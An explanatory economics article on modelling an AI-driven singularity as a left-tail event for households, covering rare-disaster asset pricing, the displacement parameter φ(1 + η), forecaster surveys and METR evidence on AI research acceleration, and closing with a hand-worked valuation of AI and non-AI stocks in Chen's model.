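# Modelling a technological singularity as a left-tail event for economic agents

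## The idea of a left-tail singularity and the tools for modelling it

In economics, a technological singularity is a sudden, very large rise in what the economy can produce, caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Some models represent it as a single jump in output, and others as growth that keeps accelerating. A small group of models considers the possibility that total output jumps while the typical household ends up poorer than before, in contrast to the usual picture of abundance for everyone.

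An economy's total consumption can grow while ordinary households consume less. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of consumption a year, of which ordinary households get 70 and the owners of private AI companies get 30. AI then raises the total to 150 and halves the households' share, from 70% to 35%. Households now consume 52.5 units, a quarter less than before, while the owners' consumption more than triples, to 97.5. The fall in the households' share is called displacement. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, uses these proportions to describe a "negative AI singularity", and also considers a larger one in which output rises tenfold and household consumption halves. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification for the paper and had AI agents derive the model and write it up. Chen acknowledges in the preface that some errors remain.

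The phrase "left-tail" comes from Wachter and Wachter (2026), who write in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that Chen considers the singularity as "a left-tail event for agents in the economy". A distribution of outcomes runs from worst on the left to best on the right, so its left tail holds outcomes that are unlikely and very bad. The label depends on whose outcomes the distribution describes. For the AI owners in the example above, the same event is in the right tail. Wachter and Wachter model AI as a rare boom in productivity and assume that wages adjust without friction, which sets aside the question of who loses.

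A milder version of the pattern already appears in mainstream forecasting. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), US output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, while labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group therefore earn about what they would have earned anyway (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.59, compared with 0.60), but wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Many people lose out while the economy booms, though their loss is well short of the 25% and 50% falls that Chen studies. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to the scenario.

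### Boom, displacement or extinction

Early economic work on the singularity defined it by growth alone. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, called it "a period of extremely rapid growth". He argued that to cause one, a technology would have to greatly raise the return on even the worst project that anyone invests in, and so would have to improve almost every form of capital. He also concluded that investment must, on balance, benefit people who do not invest.

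That last condition appears to rule out a singularity that harms ordinary households only because of an assumption about preferences. Hanson's equations require i < a, where i is the fraction of an investment's total return that the investor keeps and a is risk aversion, or how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. When i is above 1, investors gain at other people's expense. Hanson set risk aversion at 1, which forces i below 1. At a risk aversion of 4, the value Chen uses, i could be 2 or 3, and in the same equations very fast growth could occur alongside harm to everyone who does not invest.

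*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) examines how easily computing can replace labour, energy and materials. If it replaces them easily, production shifts towards the fastest-improving input, and growth can rise without bound. Otherwise, the scarce inputs constrain output however cheap computing becomes. Nordhaus's tests on US data suggested that the singularity was "not near", but they predate large language models.

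Easy replacement is the condition that lets growth take off, but it also lets firms do without workers. Nordhaus reports a result from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon that, in standard theory, workers cannot become poorer while the rate of profit also falls. So if AI makes workers poorer, owners of capital must earn at least as much per dollar invested as before. A household that owned enough of that capital would be fine, but in Chen's model it cannot buy enough, because much of the capital belongs to founders and early investors, or to companies that do not exist yet. Economists call such markets incomplete, because no tradable asset fully insures the household against the loss.

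In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, Wynne and Derr describe two extreme versions of the singularity and chart each as a path of output per person. In one, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the other, they turn malevolent and humanity dies out. A displacement singularity would be easy to overlook on such a chart, because output per person would rise just as it does in a boom.

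### From consumption to prices

To say what a household should do about any of these events, a model needs a way of comparing good and bad outcomes. Most of the work in this field uses constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption and γ (gamma) is risk aversion. "Constant relative" means that rich and poor households feel the same way about a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption. For example, a household with γ = 4 that consumes $50,000 a year might face a coin toss between $37,500 and $62,500. The toss averages $50,000, but the household would accept about $44,300 for certain instead. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, puts the usual range for γ in finance at about 2 to 5, so 4 is fairly cautious but not unusual.

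Marginal utility is the value to the household of one more unit of consumption. With CRRA utility it equals c^(−γ), so at γ = 4 a 25% fall in consumption multiplies it by about 3.2 (0.75 to the power −4), and a 50% fall multiplies it by 16. A 50% rise in consumption cuts it to about a fifth of its original level. Marginal utility grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero, but no gain in consumption can reduce it below zero.

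The Euler equation turns this into a rule for buying assets. A household should keep buying an asset until the utility it gives up today by paying for it equals the utility it expects from the payoff:

price × u′(c today) = E[β × u′(c next year) × payoff]

Here u′ is marginal utility, E is the expected value, and β (beta) measures the household's patience. Suppose β is 0.96 and consumption will certainly grow by 2%. A bond that pays $1 next year is then worth 0.96 × 1.02^(−4), or 88.7 cents, which implies a risk-free interest rate of 12.8%. Real interest rates have been far lower than that on average.

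Dividing both sides by today's marginal utility leaves a single weight on each possible future:

M = β × (c next year / c today)^(−γ)

This is the stochastic discount factor, M. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) sets out the general result that the price of any asset is the expected value of its payoff multiplied by M. Consider a claim that pays $1 only if a 1-in-100 event halves the household's consumption. M in that state is 0.96 × 16, or 15.4, so the claim is worth 15.4 cents even though its average payoff is one cent. Such a claim is a hedge, an asset that pays most when its holder is poorest. If the 1-in-100 event raised consumption by half instead, the claim would be worth about a fifth of a cent.

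Different kinds of singularity therefore affect prices very differently, as the weights at γ = 4 show (before the small adjustment for β).

| Event | Household consumption | Weight on a dollar received afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Boom for everyone | up 50% | 0.2 |
| Displacement, moderate | down 25% | 3.2 |
| Displacement, severe | down 50% | 16 |
| Extinction | none | 0 |

The weight for extinction is zero because Andrews and Farboodi assume that people do not value payments that arrive after everyone is dead. Without that assumption, the formula would give infinity when consumption reaches zero. They point out that unlimited plenty could also bring the weight to zero, since nobody would need another dollar. The best and the worst outcomes for humanity thus both make saving less attractive. Displacement makes saving more attractive, because people are still alive and badly need the money.

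The usual measure of a stock's value is its price-dividend ratio, the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend. If dividends and consumption are both certain to grow by 2% a year, each year's dividend is worth 0.96 × 1.02^(−3), or 0.905, times as much today as the one before it. The values of all future dividends add up to 0.905 / (1 − 0.905) times the current dividend, so the stock sells for about 9.5 times its dividend. Its return is then 12.8%, the same as the bond's. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect on stocks over the risk-free rate, is zero because nothing in the example is risky.

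### Why a small chance of disaster can dominate

Ordinary economic ups and downs barely change these numbers, but a small chance of a large loss can change them a lot. If consumption growth is 0% or 4% with equal chance, instead of a certain 2%, the interest rate in the bond example falls from 12.8% to 12.3%. If growth is steady except for a 1% chance that consumption falls by a quarter, the rate falls to 10.1%. With a 1% chance that consumption halves, it falls to −3.1%, because the household wants savings for the bad state so much that it will pay to hold them. This is called precautionary saving.

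The idea entered finance as an explanation for why stocks had returned so much more than safe assets. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott noted that US stocks had returned about 7% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, against 0.8% for safe assets. Their model, which included only ordinary fluctuations, could produce an equity premium of at most about 0.4%, compared with 6.2% in the data. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept their model and added a rare crash. When output halved in a crash, a crash probability of 0.3% a year and a risk aversion of 5.3 gave a premium of 6.15% and a risk-free return of 0.89%, very close to the historical figures. When output fell by only a quarter, Rietz needed a crash probability of about 0.8% or more and a risk aversion above 8.

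Few economists took this up at first. Barro thought this was mainly because they believed Rietz had assumed disasters too large and too frequent to be realistic, so he counted actual disasters. Across 35 countries in the twentieth century, he found 60 episodes in which output per person fell by 15% or more, excluding the demobilisations that followed wars. That is a 1.7% chance per country per year. The falls averaged 29% and reached 64% in Germany and Greece around the Second World War.

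Adding those disasters to the model at γ = 4 raised the equity premium from 0.16% to 3.6%, or to 5.4% after allowing for company debt, and lowered the expected return on government bills from 12.7% to 3.5%. The price-earnings ratio roughly doubled, from 9.7 to 19.6, even though the economy had become riskier. Barro's explanation is that the added risk makes investors want to move from stocks into safe assets but also to save more overall, and at this level of risk aversion the second effect is larger.

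The results depend heavily on γ and even more on the size of the loss. Lowering γ from 4 to 3 cuts the premium before company debt from 3.6% to 1.6%. To reach a premium of 7% at γ = 4, with company debt included, Barro needs a disaster probability of 1.0% a year if every disaster halves output, and 13.9% if every disaster cuts it by a quarter. He also tried adding equally large and equally likely windfalls, and the pricing results stayed similar because extra consumption is worth little to people who already have plenty.

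In the models of Rietz and Barro, stock returns are only as volatile as dividends, whereas real stock returns are far more volatile. Wachter (2008), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, closed much of this gap by letting the probability of disaster change over time, so that stock prices move with it even in years without a disaster. (Jessica Wachter is also one of the two economists behind the "left-tail" description of Chen's paper.) She replaced CRRA utility with a form that separates dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time, which reduces the effect on interest rates. At γ = 4, her formula implies that each extra percentage point of disaster probability lowers the risk-free rate by 8 points if disasters halve consumption, and by 0.8 points if they cut it by a quarter. In the simpler bond example, the falls were about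 16 and 2.7 points. By the time of a later survey by Tsai and Wachter, *Disaster Risk and Its Implications for Asset Pricing*, the approach had become a leading contender after more than two decades of dormancy.

The rare-disaster model needs some changes before it can describe a singularity. Rietz, Barro and Wachter all assume a single representative household that consumes whatever the economy produces, so output and household consumption collapse together. In a displacement singularity, output rises while household consumption falls, and M has to follow the household's consumption. The assets that protect people may also be different. In Barro's figures for the Great Depression, stocks lost about 15% a year after inflation while government bills gained 7.5%. In the Second World War both lost heavily, and bills did worse. In a singularity, shares in AI companies could rise while the household's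 consumption fell, which would make some stocks a hedge against the disaster.

Barro's list of 60 past disasters is the hardest thing to replace, because no singularity has ever happened. Modellers must therefore use judgement to estimate both its annual probability and the size of the household's loss, or infer them from market prices and investment. By Barro's arithmetic, a twofold error in the loss can matter as much as a fourteenfold error in the probability.

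## Specifying the event: output, household income and annual probability

A modeller has to choose how output changes, how much of it the household gets, whether people survive, whether the event can recur and how likely it is in a given year. Some of these choices look technical but determine whether the event is a disaster for the household.

### The change in output

The simplest form of the event is a one-off jump. In Chen's model, total consumption grows by 2% a year until a singularity multiplies it by 1 + η, then continues growing at 2% from the higher level. The main case has η = 0.5, a rise of 50%, and the large case has η = 9, a tenfold rise. At 2% a year, consumption would take about 20 years to grow by half and 116 years to grow tenfold.

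A modeller can instead raise the growth rate permanently. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of around 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate, from Tom Davidson's 2021 work. At 30%, output rises by half in about 19 months and tenfold in just under nine years.

A jump in output and faster growth affect the household very differently. Suppose the event leaves it a quarter poorer and its share of consumption then stays fixed. It recovers in about 15 years at 2% growth, but in 13 months at 30% growth. To keep getting poorer while output grows by 30% a year, it would have to lose more than 23% of its share every year. A jump followed by normal growth is therefore the form most likely to produce a lasting loss, and Chen's results depend on that form more than the choice of η might suggest.

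The last possibility is growth that keeps accelerating. Nordhaus gets this from a standard growth model in which firms use labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and the like. The growth rate of output is

g(Y) = a × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − a) × n

Here K is the amount of information capital, A is its productivity, and n is the growth rate of labour. The weight a is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%, and in competitive markets it equals capital's share of income. The outcome depends on how a changes as computing gets cheaper, which depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). This elasticity measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change.

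If σ is below 1, firms spend a smaller and smaller share of their budgets on computing as it gets cheaper. The weight a falls towards zero, and output per person eventually stops growing. If σ is 1, a is constant and growth settles at a steady rate. With a at one third and A improving by 10% a year, output per person grows by 5% a year. If σ is above 1, a rises towards 1, and the economy consists almost entirely of capital producing more capital. Output is then proportional to A × K, and because people invest a fixed fraction of output, the growth rate of K is proportional to A. With A improving by 10% a year, the growth rate of K doubles about every seven years.

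In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ = 1.25 and a 10% annual improvement, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years. He also concludes that consumers could not cause a singularity by shifting their spending towards computing, because growth in total consumption would only approach the growth rate of the computing sector.

Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He looked for six signs of it in US data series, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

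| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peak in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
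| Information capital a rising part of all capital | Rising, though not for computers in the latest years | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Unmeasured productivity gains showing up outside the IT industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The "century away" figures are straight-line projections. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches 80%, and the US trend would reach that share around 2100. Such projections are weak evidence about a technology that barely existed when Nordhaus made them. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, capital's share rises from 40% to 55% by 2030, at least eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus projected, and growth reaches 15.4% a year.

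Korinek and colleagues get very fast growth without assuming a high elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set it at 0.5, which by itself would hold growth back, but they also let AI take over a growing fraction of the tasks. Their model cannot produce a singularity because it leaves out important feedback between automation and research, and they regard the modelled effects on innovation as probably a lower bound. The model is still a useful guide to η, since a few years of very fast growth can badly hurt a household whether or not a singularity follows.

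### Who gets the output

If the household keeps a fraction φ (phi) of its former share of consumption, its own consumption changes by a factor of φ(1 + η). The event is left-tail for the household only if

φ(1 + η) < 1

The larger the rise in output, the more of its share the household has to lose before it is worse off.

| Rise in output | Break-even φ | Break-even share for a household group that started with 70% |
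|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 64% |
| 50% | 0.67 | 47% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 35% |
| 900% | 0.10 | 7% |

In Chen's main case φ is 0.5, well below the break-even value of 0.67. If φ were also 0.5 in the tenfold case, households would end up five times richer. Chen instead sets it at 0.05, which cuts the households' share from 70% to 3.5%. The intuition is that an AI capable of raising output tenfold would displace far more labour. That is plausible, but the model doesn't require it, and households lose in the tenfold case only because Chen assumes that φ falls by a larger factor than output rises.

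In Nordhaus's simulation, by contrast, capital ends up with nearly all the income, yet wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80. In a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, the wage is proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ. With σ = 1.25, a tenfold rise in output per worker cuts labour's share by 37% but multiplies the wage by 6.3. The exponent is positive for any finite σ, so wages rise whenever output per worker does, and improvements in capital alone cannot make workers poorer in this model, however far their share falls.

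φ(1 + η) drops below 1 only if something else happens, such as AI taking over tasks faster than the economy can build capital for the displaced workers to use. Korinek and colleagues test this by varying how strongly the capital stock responds to a rise in the rental price of capital. If it responds strongly, new capital competes away the extra returns and more of the gains go to wages. The table shows their extreme scenario in 2030, with total labour income calculated from their figures for output and labour's share.

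| Rise in the capital stock when its rental price rises by 1% | GDP compared with no AI | Labour's share of income | Total labour income compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21% | 41% | about −17% |
| 3% (main case) | +32% | 45% | about the same |
| 6% | +37% | 47% | about +7% |
| Unlimited | +43% | 49% | about +17% |

The same advance in AI can be good or bad for workers as a group, depending on how quickly companies can build data centres and other capital. A left-tail event for workers does not need a very large rise in output. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case with smaller productivity gains, heavy automation and slow-growing capital, in which GDP rises by 7.2% while labour income falls by 4.3% of GDP, or about 7% of what workers would have earned.

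These averages do not show how particular households fare. In the main version of the extreme scenario, total pay in office and professional jobs is 31% lower than it would be without AI, counting the unemployed as earning nothing. Total capital income is 81% higher, but much of the increase comes from a 56% larger capital stock, which required additional saving. The net return on each dollar of capital is only 28% higher. A household whose pay fell by 31% and which had not added to its savings would have needed more than half of its income to come from capital to break even.

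The modeller must also decide whose φ to use. Advice to a household should use that household's φ. A model of stock prices should use the φ of the people who do most of the buying and selling at the margin. Chen assumes that a typical household does this trading and that the owners of private AI capital do not. According to Karger and colleagues, the richest 10% of US households held 71% of the country's wealth in 2023. If wealthy investors with stakes in private AI companies also set the price of public shares, the relevant φ could be close to 1 or above it, even while most people lose.

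### Gains that belong to future companies

In a model published in 2012 by the economists Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, investors can only partly protect themselves from displacement by owning the companies that cause it, because innovation arrives through new companies whose founders have not yet entered the economy. Chen takes the main idea about displacement and incomplete markets from this model.

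Suppose a household owns every company, and together they earn profits of 100. New companies then appear, and total profits rise to 150, of which the new companies earn 90. The household's profits fall to 60 even though it held a perfectly diversified portfolio. In terms of the condition above, φ is 0.4, η is 0.5, and φ(1 + η) is 0.6. The household can buy shares in the new companies once they go public, but by then the price includes the value of the expected profits, and the founders and early investors receive that value.

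The missing trade would have to take place before the companies exist. Nobody can sell today's household a claim on the future profits of people who may still be at school. The household can instead buy existing shares that tend to do well when innovation speeds up. In the 2012 model, as Chen describes it, growth stocks play this role, and investors accept lower returns on them because they offer some protection.

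In that model, displacement is continuous, with each new cohort of companies taking a little from the existing ones. Chen replaces this with a sudden event and a fixed group of AI owners, so no new companies enter. This is convenient, but the modeller must then pick φ instead of deriving it from how many companies enter and how much they take. The simplification also leaves out which companies in today's AI industry will receive the gains. The household can buy much of the protection it needs if most of the gains go to companies that are already public, but not if they go to private companies or to ones that do not exist yet.

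### Extinction and post-scarcity

Some singularities end the usual connection between wealth and well-being. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, consider two of them. In "doom", AI kills everyone. In "bliss", growth is so fast that nothing is scarce any more. They put both into a model by choosing a random date T, after which a person's well-being no longer depends on what assets they own. The stochastic discount factor for a payoff h years from now then becomes

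M = β^h × u′(C in h years) / u′(C today) if T has not arrived, and 0 if it has

Doom and bliss affect M only through the date T. A bond that pays $1 after T is worth nothing to its owner in either case. Two investors who agree on T but disagree about whether it brings death or plenty would pay the same price for every asset, so market data cannot distinguish the two beliefs in this model.

Doom and bliss both push interest rates up. The bond in the previous section returned 12.8% with no risk. Adding a 1% annual chance of either outcome raises the return to 13.9%, because buyers will pay 1% less for a dollar they may have no use for. A 1% chance of an event that halves consumption instead lowers the return to −3.1%. A modeller who confuses displacement with either extreme will therefore get both the direction and the size of the change in interest rates wrong.

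The bliss result is exact only if assets stop mattering. With the usual utility function, a household that becomes ten times richer still values another dollar, but at γ = 4 it values that dollar only 1/10,000 as much as before. If a stock also paid ten times the dividend, its dividends would be worth 1/1,000 as much to the household as before. At γ = 1 the two effects would cancel and the dividends would be worth the same as before, so an economist could distinguish a boom from an extinction by looking at stocks. At the levels of risk aversion common in finance, the difference is probably too small to see.

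Andrews and Farboodi note that prices can still provide information about growth. The price of a risky asset divided by the price of a safe one depends only on what investors expect if T does not arrive, so this ratio could help separate beliefs about ordinary consumption growth from beliefs about T, though it would not help separate doom from bliss.

Chen includes extinction but not bliss of this kind. The parameter ξ (xi) is the chance that a singularity, if it happens, kills everyone, and Chen tries values from 0 to 20%. With a 1% annual probability of a singularity and ξ at 20%, the household faces a 0.8% chance of displacement and a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, which is all that is necessary for pricing.

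For decisions about whether to build the AI at all, the model also needs a value for being alive. The standard utility function is negative at every level of consumption when γ is above 1, and Chen gives extinction a utility of zero, so extinction ranks above any life, however rich. This ranking does not affect what a household buys if it only trades bonds, because it cannot change the probability of extinction. A government choosing how fast to develop AI can change that probability, so it would need a more sensible value.

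### Whether the event can happen again

In Chen's pricing model, singularities can happen any number of times, and each one multiplies households' share of consumption by φ. After two events in the main case, households that began with 70% of consumption have 17.5%, and they consume 56% of what they otherwise would. To assess whether a household would want to block AI, Chen allows only one event, after which the economy grows steadily for ever.

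Allowing the event to repeat can greatly change the value of a future dollar, because marginal utility rises steeply as consumption falls. At 1% a year, the chance of exactly one event in 30 years is 22%, and the chance of exactly two is 3.3%. If each event halves consumption and γ is 4, a dollar in 30 years' time has a weight of 16 after one event and 256 after two, compared with 1 after none. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 3.6 for one event and 8.4 for two, so futures with two singularities contribute more than twice as much to the dollar's value as futures with one. If each event cuts consumption by only a quarter, the order reverses, with about 0.7 for one event and 0.3 for two.

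The assumption should therefore depend on what the event represents. An AI that could do every job would displace workers once, leaving little for a second event to take away, while a series of narrower advances could displace workers several times. Korinek and colleagues, for instance, model AI's effect only on office and professional work up to 2030 and leave out rapid progress in robots, which could later displace other workers. Allowing two or three events seems easier to defend than allowing an unlimited number.

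Chen also keeps the annual probability constant after a singularity, as if the first one carried no information about the next. The probability could just as well rise, because better AI speeds up further research, or fall to zero, because the transition is over.

### The annual probability

Chen uses annual probabilities between 0.1% and 1%. A household faces the risk every year, so the risk accumulates. If p is the annual probability, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

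| Annual probability | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 4% | 34% | 71% |

The table includes a 4% row because an investment model discussed later gives an estimate of about that size, based on share prices. At 4% a year, the event will probably happen before someone starting a 30-year mortgage makes the last payment. Above about 2.3% a year, the probability over 30 years is more than one half, so "low-probability event" is a misleading description for most decisions about careers, housing or pensions. It could still be fair for a trader who looks one year ahead.

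The probability p also has to fit the chosen loss. At γ = 4, a 1% chance of losing a quarter of consumption has about the same weight in asset prices as a 0.2% chance of losing half.

### What forecasters expect

The best evidence on probabilities comes from a survey that Karger and colleagues ran between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI systems outperform people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, reports that the average economist gave this a 14% chance. Spread over the roughly four years to 2030, that is between 3% and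 4% a year.

This is only the probability of capable AI. A left-tail singularity also requires output to surge and the household to end up worse off. The economists doubted that even rapid progress would cause a surge. Their reasons included the decades that earlier technologies such as electricity took to spread, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. Assuming the rapid scenario, their median forecast for GDP growth was 3.3% a year in 2025–29 and 3.5% in 2045–49, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for the later period. AI experts expected 5.3% in 2045–49, and no group's forecast was close to 30%.

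They also did not expect the typical household to lose. Extending their growth forecasts gives a 2050 GDP of $54.7 trillion with rapid progress, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. They put median household income at $100,000 with rapid progress, 7% more than the $93,175 in their overall forecast. So φ(1 + η) is about 1.07 and φ is about 0.86, which means the typical household's income rises, but by less than output. The AI experts were more optimistic about growth but less so about households, and put median income at $95,000 in the rapid scenario.

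Median forecasts do not show how likely a tail event is, since a person can expect a mild outcome and still think a terrible one possible. The survey did not ask directly about the chance that household consumption collapses, and its closest figure is for the labour force. In the rapid scenario, the economists' combined forecasts give about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives 2%, or roughly 0.08% a year until 2050.

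That estimate is crude, since people might stop working because they are rich, and rapid progress could start after 2030. Combined with the figure for capable AI, it gives a range of about 0.1% to 4% a year, and Chen's values are in the lower part of that range. The value a modeller should choose within it depends mostly on beliefs about economics. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they differed on how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they differed on how fast AI would improve.

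### Evidence from the pace of AI research

The survey closed before some evidence on AI progress appeared. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined METR's results for publicly available models and concluded that the models' skills useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

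In Karger and colleagues' "moderate" scenario for 2030, AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. METR's time horizons (how long people take on tasks that AI completes 50% of the time) are only a partial guide to how close AI is to that level, because a 50% success rate is far from human reliability and the scenario also requires robots and self-driving taxis. The growth rate of the horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, and the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

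METR also looked at whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

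Readers have drawn different conclusions from this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

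His argument describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. The middle step is the weak point, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labour may be a poor substitute for it. This is Nordhaus's question about substitution, applied to a laboratory instead of a whole economy. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument, but that computing power could still become a constraint later.

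Even a continued acceleration would have to spread from AI laboratories to the rest of the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' model, physical tasks hold research back, and the faster discovery of ideas adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The model was not built to capture runaway research, so this result does not rule out a large effect, but it does show that the gap between METR's findings and a jump in output could be wide. Evidence about AI research raises the estimated probability of capable AI, and probably of a surge in output, but it provides almost no information about φ.

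A constant annual probability is harder to defend when the timing of the risk matters. If the risk is 0.5% a year for ten years, then 1% for ten years, then 2% for ten years, the total chance of a singularity over 30 years is about 30%. Reversing the order leaves that total unchanged but raises the chance in the first decade from 5% to 18%. If AI is approaching a critical period now, and the danger falls once people know how the transition turned out, the falling pattern is more realistic, and households have much less time to prepare.

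## Valuing stocks when households fear displacement

A household that could lose a quarter of its consumption in a singularity should be willing to pay extra for anything that pays off when that happens. Chen's model calculates how much extra it would pay for shares in AI companies, and how much for all other shares.

### The household, the AI owners and their assets

A typical household sets the prices of listed shares, and the owners of private AI capital consume whatever the household does not. A singularity multiplies the household's consumption by φ(1 + η), which is 0.75 in the baseline, where φ and η are both 0.5.

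Chen divides listed companies into AI stocks, which pay a fraction θ (theta) of all dividends, and non-AI stocks, which pay the rest. A singularity moves part of the non-AI fraction over to AI:

new θ = θ + Δθ × (1 − θ)

With θ at 0.15 and Δθ at 0.2, the AI fraction rises from 15% to 32%. Chen sets total dividends equal to total consumption. The table adds dividends to the earlier example of an economy that starts with 100 units of consumption, and it leaves out the ordinary 2% growth.

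| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 100 | 150 |
| Household consumption | 70 | 52.5 |
| Dividends from AI stocks | 15 | 48 |
| Dividends from non-AI stocks | 85 | 102 |

Dividends from AI stocks more than triple, and those from non-AI stocks rise by a fifth. Both pay more when the household is poorer, so both are hedges, and AI stocks are the better hedge.

If the household could also buy the AI owners' private shares, which Chen calls restricted equity, it could insure itself against displacement, and most of the extra value of AI stocks would disappear.

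In this model, households cannot escape the loss from displacement by buying listed AI stocks. The parameter φ describes what a household has left after all its investments, including these stocks, have paid off. When fear of displacement makes every household want more of the same shares, the price rises until they are content with what they already hold.

The accounting is loose, because if listed companies' dividends add up to all of consumption, nothing is left for wages or payouts from restricted equity, although both are central to the argument. This does not affect the price-dividend ratios, which depend on the growth of dividends, not their level. The more serious problem is that Chen chooses φ and Δθ separately. In reality, when more of AI's profits go to private companies, the household loses more and its listed AI shares pay less, so the hedge could be weakest when the household's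 losses are largest.

### From the Euler equation to a price

Let v be a stock's price-dividend ratio. Dividing both sides of the Euler equation by today's dividend gives

v = E[M × (dividend next year / dividend today) × (v next year + 1)]

The 1 is next year's dividend, and "v next year" is the price, measured in dividends, at which the household could then sell the stock. Next year has three possible outcomes.

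| What happens | Probability | M | Dividend growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No singularity | 1 − p | β(1 + g)^(−γ) | 1 + g |
| Singularity, people survive | p(1 − ξ) | β(1 + g)^(−γ) × [φ(1 + η)]^(−γ) | (1 + g) × Γ |
| Singularity, extinction | pξ | 0 | does not matter |

Here g is ordinary growth, ξ is the chance that a singularity kills everyone, and Γ (capital gamma) is the factor by which a singularity multiplies the stock's dividends. From the previous table, Γ is 48/15, or 3.2, for AI stocks and 102/85, or 1.2, for non-AI stocks.

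Suppose for now that v is the same next year whatever happens. The equation becomes v = A × (v + 1), where

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × {1 − p + p(1 − ξ) × [φ(1 + η)]^(−γ) × Γ}

and therefore

v = A / (1 − A)

A is the value today of next year's dividend, as a fraction of this year's dividend. When p is zero, A is 0.905 and every stock sells for about 9.5 times its dividend, as in the earlier example with certain growth. The amount a singularity adds to A depends on the household's marginal utility after the event multiplied by the jump in the stock's dividends.

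### The baseline worked by hand

In this example, p is 1% a year and there is no risk of extinction. After a singularity, the household's marginal utility is 0.75^(−4), or 3.16, times what it would otherwise have been.

A claim on the dividends of all listed companies has Γ = 1.5, because total dividends rise with total consumption. This gives A = 0.9046 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.5) = 0.9385, so the claim is worth 0.9385/0.0615, or about 15.25 times its dividends. For non-AI stocks, with Γ = 1.2, A is 0.9299 and the stocks are worth about 13.26 times their dividends.

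AI stocks are whatever is left. A claim that pays 1 unit of total dividends contains 0.85 units from non-AI stocks and 0.15 from AI stocks, so the AI ratio is

(15.25 − 0.85 × 13.26) / 0.15 ≈ 26.5

Chen's table gives the same figure, but Chen uses a longer method. A computer program starts from a distant future in which nearly all dividends come from AI and works backwards one singularity at a time. The subtraction is a check that does not appear in the paper. It works because total dividends and non-AI dividends each jump by a fixed factor in every singularity, so their ratios are constant.

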